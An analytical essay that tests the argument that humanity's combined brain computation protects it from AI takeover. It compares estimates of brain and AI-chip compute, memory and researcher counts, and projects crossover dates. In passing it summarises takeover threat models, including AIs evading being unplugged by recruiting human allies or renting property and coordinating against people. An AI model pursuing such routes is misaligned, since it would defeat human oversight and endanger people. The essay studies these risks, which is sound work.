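# Does humanity's total brainpower outweigh that of machines? Computing totals and the poor combining of human effort in AI risk debates

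## The claim that humanity outweighs any AI in total brainpower

The total-brainpower argument is an objection to the idea that artificial intelligence could take control of the world from people. It holds that eight billion human brains together perform far more computation than any machine, and that no AI can overpower humanity until its own computation comes close to that total. If the argument works, it is useful as well as comforting, because it sets a minimum amount of hardware needed for a takeover, and people can count how much hardware exists.

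Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, states the claim compactly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), though he rejects it. People may be tempted to multiply seven billion humans by neurons per person, synapses (the junctions between neurons) per neuron and firing rate, get about 10^26 operations per second, and conclude that an AI with much less than that cannot compete with the human species. Yudkowsky thinks so much human effort is lost before it reaches any given scientific problem that a moderately well-funded project might be able to buy enough computing power to match what remains.

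The claim comes from a dispute about how fast AI might improve. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo any person at every intellectual activity would also outdo people at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Whether one happens depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies away if each neutron produces fewer than one further neutron on average and grows if it produces more than one.

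People who expect AI progress to fizzle point out that many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. People who expect an explosion reply that an AI, unlike a person, can use its gains to build itself a larger and faster brain. An intermediate view is that the world economy will continue to set the pace, because any one AI is small compared with seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but adds that Hanson had not confirmed it. The total-brainpower argument expresses that difference in size as a number.

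A takeover differs from an explosion in that AI systems gain enough power to override humanity as a whole, however hard people resist. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses the blunter word "defeat" for an outcome in which everyone is dead, enslaved or forcibly confined. He sets aside whether an AI would want this and asks only whether an attempt could succeed. The total-brainpower argument also concerns only this capacity.

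### Four premises

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises.

1. *Ability follows computation.* A system that performs more operations per second can do more cognitive work. This fails if systems with equal computation differ widely in what they achieve, because one has better software or better training.
2. *Human computation adds up across people.* The computing power of a population is that of one brain times the number of brains. This fails if what a group achieves grows more slowly than its headcount.
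3. *Machine computation is much smaller than the human total.* This fails once the world's AI chips, running good enough software, reach the same range.
4. *An AI must rival the human total before it can overpower humanity.* This fails if a smaller amount of thinking, aimed at the right things, is enough to win.

The conclusion is that no AI can overpower humanity until machine computation has grown enormously. This conclusion depends on all four premises, so anyone who rejects one but still accepts the conclusion needs another premise in its place.

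Some version of premise 1 has serious defenders. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who runs a marketplace for rented AI chips, argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) that, given a flexible enough design and a learning method that works, intelligence is proportional to the computation used in training. On his account, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with no special trick. But the relation between computation and ability is still loose. Yudkowsky notes that a crude count gives a single brain 10^16 operations per second, yet a pocket calculator beats it at multiplying whole numbers. Software also changes how much computation a given ability requires. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that the computation needed to train a system to the level of a landmark 2012 image-recognition model has since fallen about threefold a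 year. So the premise is plausible as a comparison between systems running similar software, but much weaker as a comparison between a brain and a chip.

Unlike the other premises, premise 3 can be true one year and false a few years later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and spending on hardware about 2.5 times. Multiplying these by the threefold gain from better algorithms gives 11.25, which they round down to 10. This is their estimate of yearly growth in "effective compute", or hardware adjusted for how well the software uses it, and they warn that each factor is uncertain. At that pace, an AI with a thousandth of the human total would catch up in three years. Without the software gains, it would take a little over five. Someone who relies on premise 3 can therefore argue only about a particular period, and needs one of the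 other premises to argue about AI in general.

### What computation means for a brain and for a chip

A chip's basic unit of work in AI is the floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format much like scientific notation. Engineers measure the speed of a chip, or of a building full of chips, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^18 is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, larger than 10^15.

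The brain's neurons send electrical pulses to one another across synapses, and each synapse strengthens or weakens a pulse's effect on the cell that receives it. To express this in "operations per second", somebody has to decide what to count. Yudkowsky's tempting sum treats every firing of every synapse as one operation. This measures the amount of neural activity, so the total would be the same for a genius, an average person and someone asleep if their neurons fired at the same rate.

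The other approach starts from performance. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts, used four estimation methods, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. Many discussions use that number as one "brain-equivalent", but a computer with that much hardware would still need the right software to match a brain.

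The two figures for a single brain, 10^16 and 10^15, differ by one order of magnitude, which is close by the standards of this subject. But they measure different things, and the total-brainpower argument needs the figure for performance, because a contest depends on what the brains can do. The number of synapses firing is at best a proxy for that.

### Training a model and running copies of it

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers. During training, the system works through a vast amount of data and adjusts those numbers a little at a time until its outputs are good. Running the model means using the finished list to answer a question or carry out a task. Developers pay to train each model once, but they pay to run it every time it is used. They can load the same trained model onto many machines, so many copies can work at once.

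The distinction matters here because training takes far more computation than running does. Karnofsky gives an example with figures adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose the first AI able to do more or less any intellectual job that a person can do remotely takes a total of 10^30 floating-point operations to train, and each copy needs 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years. So whoever trained the model could use the same amount of computation to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, which he puts at five billion. He calls this a starting point, since the copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

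Three hundred million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each come to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, or 0.03 percent of the supposed human total of 10^26, even though they would match a large country's workforce in number. Most of this discrepancy arises because Karnofsky assumes that a copy with human-like skills needs 10^14 FLOP/s, while the synapse count credits each person with a hundred times as much. If he is right, the 10^26 figure overstates the computation machines would need to match humanity by a factor of a hundred, even before considering any doubts about how well people work together. If a human-level copy instead needs 10^16 FLOP/s, the same computation runs only about three million of them.

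People have no counterpart to this split. Each person goes through something like their own training run, lasting two decades or more, and nobody can copy the result into another person's head. Yudkowsky contrasts schooling each new scientist for years with photocopying Einstein. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy of software includes the memories as well as the program.

### Three questions that the argument runs together

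"Humanity has more brainpower" can mean several things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Given an agreed rate for converting between brains and chips, we can count whether humanity or machines have more computation. Premises 1 to 3 are supposed to settle this question.

The side with less total brainpower could easily focus more brainpower on a single problem. Most human thinking at any moment goes to driving, cooking, stocking shelves and other tasks. Yudkowsky frames his whole reply around this issue, asking how much human computing power is "available to be focused" on a scientific or technical problem.

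Definitions of superintelligence differ widely in how many people a machine must outperform. Good's 1965 definition required it to beat any one person. Genewein and colleagues require a system that, on virtually any task, reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system must also do this in perhaps a tenth of the time. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rates systems by the size of the human group they can beat and the time that group gets. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he says that by superintelligence he typically means a system that beats eight billion people working together for a year.

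The DeepMind standard comes to a few hundred thousand person-years and Ngo's to eight billion, a gap of roughly four orders of magnitude. The first is about the size of an existing research field, while a collaboration on the scale of the second has never taken place. Genewein and colleagues also specify that their human benchmark is the best that people could do, whether as an ideally sized group or as one outstanding individual, which allows for the possibility that a larger group does worse.

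Thinking is only one of several things that would decide a conflict. Humans also own the buildings, the power supply and the off switch. Karnofsky grants that the ability to unplug servers would make things harder for hostile AIs, and most of his scenario concerns how they might get around it, for example by recruiting human allies or renting property that officially belongs to someone else. AIs could lead on both computation and focus and still lose because they were unplugged first. Either side could also win with less of both if it found a weapon the other couldn't defend against.

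The comparison also depends on which side humanity's computers and AI systems belong to. Cannell includes them in the human total, which makes that total much harder for any other AI to match. Karnofsky thinks they belong in the AI total if AIs are willing to coordinate with one another against people. Counting chips can't settle this disagreement, which could easily change the result by more than any dispute about synapses.

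### Where the disputants part ways

Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about this since 2008, in a long exchange of essays and a live debate in 2011. They later collected both in one volume. Yudkowsky focuses mostly on premise 2, the adding up of people, and partly on premise 1.

Hanson doubts that one AI would pull ahead of everybody. In *AI Risk Again*, a March 2023 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he expects that AI may one day have the world economy doubling every few months, but with each venture still a small part of the whole. For a single small venture to become more powerful than the rest of the world, other AIs included, it would have to keep its key innovation from its rivals throughout its growth and be extremely good at managing internal coordination problems that would by then be enormous. The last condition applies the standard complaint about human groups to machines. Yudkowsky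 describes a Hansonian rule of asking, for every obstacle that holds humans back, why a similar one would not hold back AIs. He calls the question wise, though he often disagrees with Hanson about the answers.

Cannell concentrates on premise 4. He writes that anything that can clearly overpower humanity must, almost by definition, be more intelligent than humanity, and so must use the computation and energy that such intelligence requires. He concedes elsewhere in the discussion that a takeover would probably require less.

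Karnofsky disputes premise 3 while accepting something close to premise 4. He says what matters is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. But he expects the AIs to catch up, and his argument doesn't require them to be cleverer than people.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo judges that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating, because evolution has fitted the parts of one brain together far more tightly than two people can ever fit. This counts against simply adding up brainpower. But he also observes that no single human was clever enough to take the world from the chimpanzees. Millions of humans did it through culture built up over generations, so a collective can be formidable even when it combines its members' efforts badly. Ngo also suspects that totals seldom decide anything. He expects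 the hard part for an AI to be gaining the ability to do a task at all, after which it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power.

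## Counting the world's brains and the world's AI chips

Checking premise 3, that machine computation is much smaller than the human total, requires estimates of the total computation of all human brains and all AI chips. The chip estimate is accurate to within a factor of about two, but the brain estimate could be off by a factor of a hundred in either direction. Most of the uncertainty about when machine computation would exceed the human total therefore comes from neuroscience.

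### Two totals for humanity

Yudkowsky's tempting calculation multiplies seven billion people by 10^11 neurons each, 10^3 synapses per neuron and 100 firings a second, which gives 7 × 10^25 operations per second. The firing rate is doubtful. Some neurons can fire a hundred times a second, but Carlsmith puts the average across the brain between once every ten seconds and once a second. At one firing a second, the total drops to 7 × 10^23.

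Carlsmith's own figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain gives a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s for eight billion people, about a ninth of Yudkowsky's total. The reliability of the per-brain figure depends on the four methods behind it.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic it would take to imitate the brain's working parts. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signal a second, the brain passes on 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The main worry is that the estimate leaves out something important that neurons do, such as elaborate processing inside each cell.

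The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job engineers can already imitate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex. It takes the computation that the artificial version needs and scales it up to the whole brain. The results fall in much the same range, but the method assumes that the rest of the brain resembles that part and that the artificial version does the same job.

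The limit method uses physics to cap how much computing the brain can do. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every floating-point operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations than that. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith gives less than a 10 percent chance that matching a brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

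The communication method compares the signal traffic between neurons with what computers can carry between their parts. Carlsmith sketches this method but doesn't get a figure he would rely on.

Carlsmith's 10^15 is in the middle of a wide range. If we accept the mechanistic range, the total for all human brains could be anywhere from 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^26 FLOP/s.

### The stock of AI chips in 2026

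The best count of AI chips comes from *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development. The database combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports on the five largest designers of AI chips. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many operations per second as an H100 counts as two.

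To turn this into FLOP/s, we need the speed of one H100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* rates the chip at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. That is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch uses for its count, and half as many with more precise 16-bit numbers. A single H100 therefore matches or slightly exceeds Carlsmith's figure for a brain.

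Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Six months earlier the total was about 12 million. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. That year ran from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

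Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* provides a check on this total, estimating that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. Sales were roughly four million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. Adding the next two quarters' sales at that growth rate to the total at the end of 2025 also gives about 31 million. Extrapolating for two more quarters gives around 50 million at the end of 2026, or 10^23 FLOP/s.

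The figure overstates the machines' computing power in some respects. It counts all chips that buyers have received, including some not yet installed. Epoch's best guess was that 16 million of the 20 million chips were running at the end of 2025. The figure also doesn't subtract retired chips, and it uses each chip's top rated speed, which real workloads seldom reach. But it leaves out smaller chipmakers, which understates the total. None of this changes the figure by anywhere near a factor of ten.

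*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) reaches a similar answer by a different method, starting from electricity use. The world's data centres drew about 47 gigawatts on average in 2024. Sharma subtracts the share used for cooling and other overheads, assumes that AI accounts for 5 to 30 percent of the rest, and assumes 10^12 operations per joule, which gives 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch says that the stock of chips tripled during 2025, which implies about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s at top speed. Sharma deliberately sets efficiency below the manufacturers' figures, so the two estimates agree about as well as can be expected.

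But Sharma converts the 2024 total into only about a million brain-equivalents, while the chip count gives 13 million. Most of the difference arises because Sharma assumes 10^16 FLOP/s per brain, ten times Carlsmith's figure.

This total is divided among many companies and AI systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other services. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about three million brain-equivalents at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

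### When the chips would pass the brains

In 2023, Cannell estimated the combined speed of everything Nvidia produced in 2021 at 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or five million brains at 10^15 each, and expected chips to take about a decade to overtake the world's brains. His starting point looks high for AI chips alone. According to Epoch AI's sales records, Nvidia sold roughly 270,000 H100-equivalents of data-centre AI chips in 2022, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, a tenth of his figure for the year before. Presumably he included graphics cards for gaming.

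His date has held up anyway. By Carlsmith's figure, the world's AI chips are now equivalent to 100 million human brains, so humanity's total is still 80 times larger. If the stock of chips keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, it will match humanity's total in a little under five years, in late 2031.

| FLOP/s assumed per brain | Human total (FLOP/s) | AI chips at the end of 2026, in brain-equivalents | Year chips pass brains |
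|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 2026 |
| 10^14 | 8 × 10^23 | 1 billion | 2029 |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 100 million | 2031 |
| 10^16 | 8 × 10^25 | 10 million | 2034 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | 1 million | 2036 |

Each factor of ten in the brain estimate moves the crossover date by about two and a half years. Yudkowsky's original 7 × 10^25 gives early 2034. At the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the chips have already passed the brains. The choices engineers argue about change the date much less. Counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones delays the crossover by nine months, and counting only installed chips delays it by about three months.

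The growth rate is the other big uncertainty. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, fitted to sales since 2022, was 3.3 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer figure of 2.5 leaves out the surge of 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold. At 3.3 times a year, the date in the middle row of the table would move up to 2030.

The slower figure, growth of 2.5 times a year, is a better guide, but even that will be hard to sustain. Epoch estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year, so spending would also have to rise by about 70 percent a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, and five more years of such growth would take it to about $13 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. If spending instead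 stayed flat from the end of 2026 and only the chips improved, the crossover at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain would be delayed until about 2036.

Premise 3 is therefore true today unless matching a brain takes very little compute, and it will probably remain true for another two to ten years. Anyone who relies on it should say which brain estimate they are using, because the optimistic estimates in the table justify much more comfort than the pessimistic ones.

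### Memory, bandwidth and energy

All of this assumes that FLOP/s is the right measure, which Cannell doubts. He argues that memory is the scarcer resource for machines, and that accounting for it cuts the machine total by about three orders of magnitude.

A factor like that could come from differences in memory. An H100 computes about as fast as one or two brains but has only 80 gigabytes (8 × 10^10 bytes) of fast memory. A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses. At roughly one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it holds 10^14 bytes, which would take more than a thousand H100s to store. Sharma uses 10^15 bytes per brain, which would take more than ten thousand.

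The same calculation works for the whole world. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 27,000 racks of one recent Nvidia system, with 13.4 terabytes of fast memory each, and 21,000 racks of its successor, with 20.7 terabytes each. Together these racks hold 8 × 10^17 bytes and supply about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. If the other chips have a similar ratio of memory to speed, the world's AI chips had about 2 × 10^18 bytes of fast memory at the end of 2025. That is enough memory for 20,000 brains at 10^14 bytes each, or only 2,000 at Sharma's figure, although the same chips had the speed of 40 million brains.

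Memory speed matters as well as memory size. To write each piece of text, a chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory and carry them to the circuits that do the arithmetic. The rate at which it can do this, called its memory bandwidth, often limits how fast a model runs and leaves the arithmetic circuits idle. A brain doesn't need to move data this way, because a synapse both stores its strength and applies it. Epoch AI puts the total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. If each signal crossing a synapse counts as reading one byte, and a brain handles 10^14 signals a second, a figure from the middle of Carlsmith's range, then the chips have the bandwidth of about 700,000 brains.

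Both gaps reflect the brain's sparse activity. A brain has an enormous number of connections but uses each one rarely, perhaps once a second or less. Chips hold far fewer numbers and work through them extremely fast. AI designers have made some models somewhat sparser, like the brain. Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion adjustable numbers, uses only about 3 percent of them for each piece of text.

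Comparing energy use leads to the opposite conclusion. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each use 160 gigawatts. AI data centres were using about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index as reported in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Human brains therefore use only about five times as much power as AI data centres.

| Measure | One brain | All brains | AI chips, around the end of 2025 | Human lead |
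|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 200 |
| Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | 10^14 | 8 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^19 | 10,000 |
| Memory (bytes) | 10^14 to 10^15 | 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^18 | 400,000 to 4 million |
| Power (watts) | 20 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^10 | 5 |

Comparing brains and chips by power use requires no theory of the brain, but a wasteful machine would score higher than an efficient one doing the same work. Energy is more useful as a check on the forecasts. Matching 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s would take four billion H100-equivalents. At late-2025 efficiency, including cooling and other overheads, these would draw about 7 terawatts, a third of humanity's total energy use. The 2031 date therefore depends on chips becoming much more efficient.

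Memory is the serious challenge to the FLOP/s comparison. If Cannell's figure of three orders of magnitude is right and memory grows no faster than computing power, the crossover moves from 2031 to about 2039. Whether that figure is right depends on the kind of worker the machine has to run.

Eight billion people need eight billion full sets of synapses, but copies of an AI model can share one set of stored numbers. Epoch gives the example of Kimi K2.6 running on one of the 13.4-terabyte racks. The model's trillion numbers take up 500 gigabytes in compressed form, and the rack needs to hold them only once. Each conversation then adds its own working notes, about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,000 tokens (short words or pieces of words). In Epoch's basic calculation, the rack reaches full efficiency with about 870 conversations at once. The model and the notes then average less than one gigabyte per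 copy, about a hundred-thousandth of the memory a brain would need under Cannell's objection.

The saving shrinks on longer jobs. An agent working through a large project might keep 128,000 tokens in view, and its private notes take about 4.5 gigabytes. The notes of a little over a hundred such agents take up as much memory as the model itself. Epoch estimates that the recent Nvidia racks worldwide could produce 20 billion tokens a second in short conversations but only 500 million in long ones.

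Memory would count in full if every copy had to learn different things from its own experience and store them in its own brain-sized set of parameters. Current systems don't work like that, and they do a good deal of skilled work with about a hundredth as many parameters as a brain has synapses. So Cannell's correction looks too large for many copies of one model, though it would be about right for a population of machines that differed from each other as much as people do.

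### Counting working copies

The other way to compare is to estimate how many AI workers the chips could run, leaving the brain out of the calculation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate around 10^13 tokens of text a day. To estimate how many tokens correspond to a day of a researcher's work, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two numbers gives 2 × 10^7, or 20 million researcher-equivalents. Since a day's work could easily take ten times more or fewer tokens, they give a range of two million to 200 million. By comparison, leading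 AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The estimate implies a number of FLOP/s per researcher-equivalent, which can be compared with the brain figures. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its computing went to running models for customers. If that half produces the 10^13 tokens, each researcher-equivalent takes about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This is very close to the 10^14 that Karnofsky assumed for a human-level copy and about a tenth of Carlsmith's figure for a brain. At that rate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about a billion researcher-equivalents. By this measure, humanity's lead is less than ten to one, and the relevant row of the crossover table is the one ending in 2029.

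Epoch's model of the Nvidia racks provides a rough check on the estimate scaled up from OpenAI. At 5 × 10^5 tokens per working day, those racks alone could have supported about 90 million researcher-equivalents at the end of 2025 if the work needed long contexts, as research usually does, or 3.5 billion if short contexts were enough. The range is wide, but it includes the OpenAI-based estimate.

These are counts of capacity, and they depend heavily on what "equivalent" means. Chan and colleagues acknowledge their main assumption, which is that AI systems with the skill of expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems. They might cost far more, because the first expert-level system could be a much larger model or could need to write a hundred times as much while working through a problem. A hundredfold increase in cost would reduce 20 million researcher-equivalents to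 200,000, which is still far more than the number of human researchers at any leading AI company.

A high price probably wouldn't last. Chan and colleagues cite Cottier and others, who found that the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. At the slowest of these rates, a hundredfold excess would disappear in about two years. Part of the price decline comes from cheaper hardware, so adding all of it to the growth in chips would count that part twice.

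The figure of 5 × 10^5 tokens is how much 2024 models wrote during a run of up to eight hours, and nobody had shown that they completed a researcher's full day of work in that time. A better estimate would divide by the number of tokens a system uses to finish a task that takes an expert a day. That number might be lower, because a capable system wastes less effort, or higher, because newer models reason at greater length. The tenfold margin on each side is meant to cover this uncertainty.

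OpenAI's capacity already serves about a billion people, and the company could run 20 million artificial researchers only by cutting those customers off. The researchers would also need more chips for their experiments. And the count doesn't establish whether 20 million copies working together would achieve what 20 million people would.

Still, the number of copies that chips can run is rising faster than their raw speed. Epoch's index estimates how many long-running agents a chip can serve at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in memory. By that measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips account for most of the difference, because they have more memory and faster connections between chips as well as more speed. In a test with a real model, one of them achieved only about half of what the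 index predicts, and Epoch expects growth to slow after an unusually good generation of hardware. But if this measure keeps growing faster than FLOP/s, a crossover date based on FLOP/s will be too late.

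## How much human thinking can be put to one problem

The human total counts every brain around the clock, including the hours people spend asleep, at school or driving a bus. Premise 2 is that all this computation adds up. Yudkowsky replies that very little of it reaches a given scientific problem, and that people waste much of what does. If only a thousandth of the total counts, the dates at which chips pass brains come about seven and a half years earlier.

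### Seven billion telepathic von Neumanns

Yudkowsky argues from the example of John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and design early computers. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average, so hardware of ordinary size can do at least what his did. Humanity's supposed 10^26 operations per second must therefore have at least the potential of seven billion von Neumanns. Yudkowsky also imagines them as telepathic, because talking would use some of their computation. Science in our world doesn't look like the work of seven billion telepathic von Neumanns, so humanity must perform well below what its hardware allows.

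The comparison shows a gap but not how wide it is. Machines would also fall short of the standard it sets, because sending data between chips takes time and energy that a count of FLOP/s leaves out. Part of the gap counts against premise 1 rather than premise 2. If von Neumann's brain was better wired than most, no reorganisation of science would enable ordinary people to produce his results.

### Where the effort goes

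Yudkowsky then lists the inefficiencies. Some reduce the hours of thinking spent on a problem, while others reduce what those hours achieve. He doesn't separate the two kinds, but anyone making a numerical estimate has to, or they will count the same loss twice.

By far the most hours are lost because most people are not scientists or engineers, and most scientists and engineers are working on other problems. The few who remain also need sleep and time off. A 40-hour week is 24 percent of the 168 hours available, a reduction by a factor of about four, which fits the "small integer factor" that Yudkowsky allows for this.

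Researchers don't spend all their working hours on research, either. Myers, Tham and colleagues (*New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, 2023) surveyed 4,357 professors at about 150 American universities, who expected to work roughly 50 hours a week. The share of those hours spent on research varied so much that the professors who published most per year were not always those who published most per hour of research. Administrative duties often jumped when a professor got tenure (a permanent post), which could explain much of the fall in research hours that followed.

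Having to teach every researcher separately limits how fast the number of researchers can grow, though it doesn't reduce the number at work today. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives growth of 4.4 percent a year between 2015 and 2023, which would double the world's researchers every 16 years. At recent growth rates, the stock of AI chips doubles in about nine months.

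The remaining items concern how much an hour of work achieves. Speech and writing carry far less than a brain holds. A researcher who has worked out a difficult idea can't copy that state of mind to a colleague and has to put it into sentences instead. If a thousand people need the idea, each of them has to spend some of their own thinking on rebuilding it.

Yudkowsky also suspects that some professionals systematically produce no important progress. He wonders whether our civilisation knows how to make PhDs but not scientists. In 2013 he cited as evidence that China graduated more PhDs than any other country but did not yet dominate technology. That evidence is much weaker now. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that researchers in China contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, compared with 46 for the United States. Some professionals surely contribute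 nothing, but nobody has a good figure for how many.

No one has a figure for the losses Yudkowsky attributes to scientific bureaucracy, which may discard useful contributions or steer able people towards lesser problems. There is also no figure for the fraction of a researcher's brain that works on the problem. Yudkowsky concedes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov evidently put a great deal of his brain to work on chess, although a program running at 2.8 billion operations per second was already far ahead of him. Research might make better or worse use of the brain than chess does.

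### From eight billion people to six hundred

We can measure several of these losses, at least roughly. Technical AI safety, meaning research on how to make AI systems behave as intended, is a reasonable example because people would want plenty of effort on it if they feared a takeover.

The UN Statistics Division counts 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, which is about 12 million people, or 0.15 percent of humanity. The rate ranges from 4,864 per million in Australia and New Zealand to 88 in sub-Saharan Africa, so the global share is low partly because of poverty. But even in the average member country of the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, researchers make up only 1.1 percent of the workforce.

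These figures are full-time equivalents. According to Our World in Data, which republishes them, they are calculated by dividing the hours people spend on research and development by normal working hours. A professor who teaches half the time counts as half a researcher, so discounting the 12 million for teaching and committees would subtract that time twice. The count also includes graduate students who do research.

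The number of researchers depends heavily on who counts as one. In *How many researchers are there in the world?*, Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021) compared employer surveys with a survey that asked American graduates what they did at work. International statistics gave the United States about 2.2 million full-time equivalents in research and development, including technicians and support staff. The graduates' answers implied 5.7 million, though that figure depends on the paper's choice of how much weight to give people who do a little research alongside another job. Extending the method to the world raised the total from 14 million to 23 million. If everyone who does research as a secondary activity counts as one researcher, the total reaches 97 million, which is still only 1.2 percent of humanity.

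In AI alone, Stanford HAI's figures for 21 countries in 2025 add up to about 523,000 people who have published research, filed patents or released models and data. The dataset omits China, which accounts for 29 percent of the AI publications whose country is known. Scaling up by that share gives roughly 740,000 people. Many of them will have other duties. If they spend half their time on AI research, which is a guess, they amount to 370,000 full-time workers.

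Very few of those work on safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists the organisations in the field and estimates that they have about 600 full-time equivalents on the technical side. Each organisation's figure is what the post calls an intuitive guess, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The method misses staff at AI companies who work on safety only some of the time. One commenter suspected that the true total was 50 to 100 percent higher, but even 1,200 would be tiny. Only about 120 of the 600 are at organisations that mainly study interpretability, or how to read what is going on inside a model.

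| Group | Number | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 billion people | Measured |
| Researchers in all fields | 12 million full-time equivalents | Measured, but sensitive to definition |
| People who produce AI research | 740,000 people | Measured for 21 countries, extrapolated for China |
| AI researchers | 370,000 full-time equivalents | Guess that they spend half their time on it |
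| Technical AI safety researchers | 600 full-time equivalents | Sum of guesses for each organisation |
| Interpretability researchers | 120 full-time equivalents | Sum of guesses for each organisation |

So about one person in 13 million works full-time on the problem. The table leaves out unproductive professionals, bureaucracy and the unused parts of each brain, because any number for them would be invented. It also leaves out the time and effort people spend communicating, which belong in the calculation of what a group achieves.

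These 12 million workers, each working 40 hours of a 168-hour week, supply as much brain time as 2.9 million people who never stop. At Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, that is 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 1.4 million H100s. The Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis has slightly more computing power than that. By the same conversion, the 600 safety researchers are equivalent to about 70 H100s.

If the relevant total is the brain time of working researchers, the world's AI chips exceed it about 35 times over. This undercuts the total-brainpower argument, which was that the hardware for a contest doesn't exist yet. Humanity keeps a lead on this measure only near the top of Carlsmith's range. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, all the chips together equal a million brains, about a third of what the researchers supply. To replace the world's scientists, though, a data centre would need software as capable as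 they are, as well as enough computing power.

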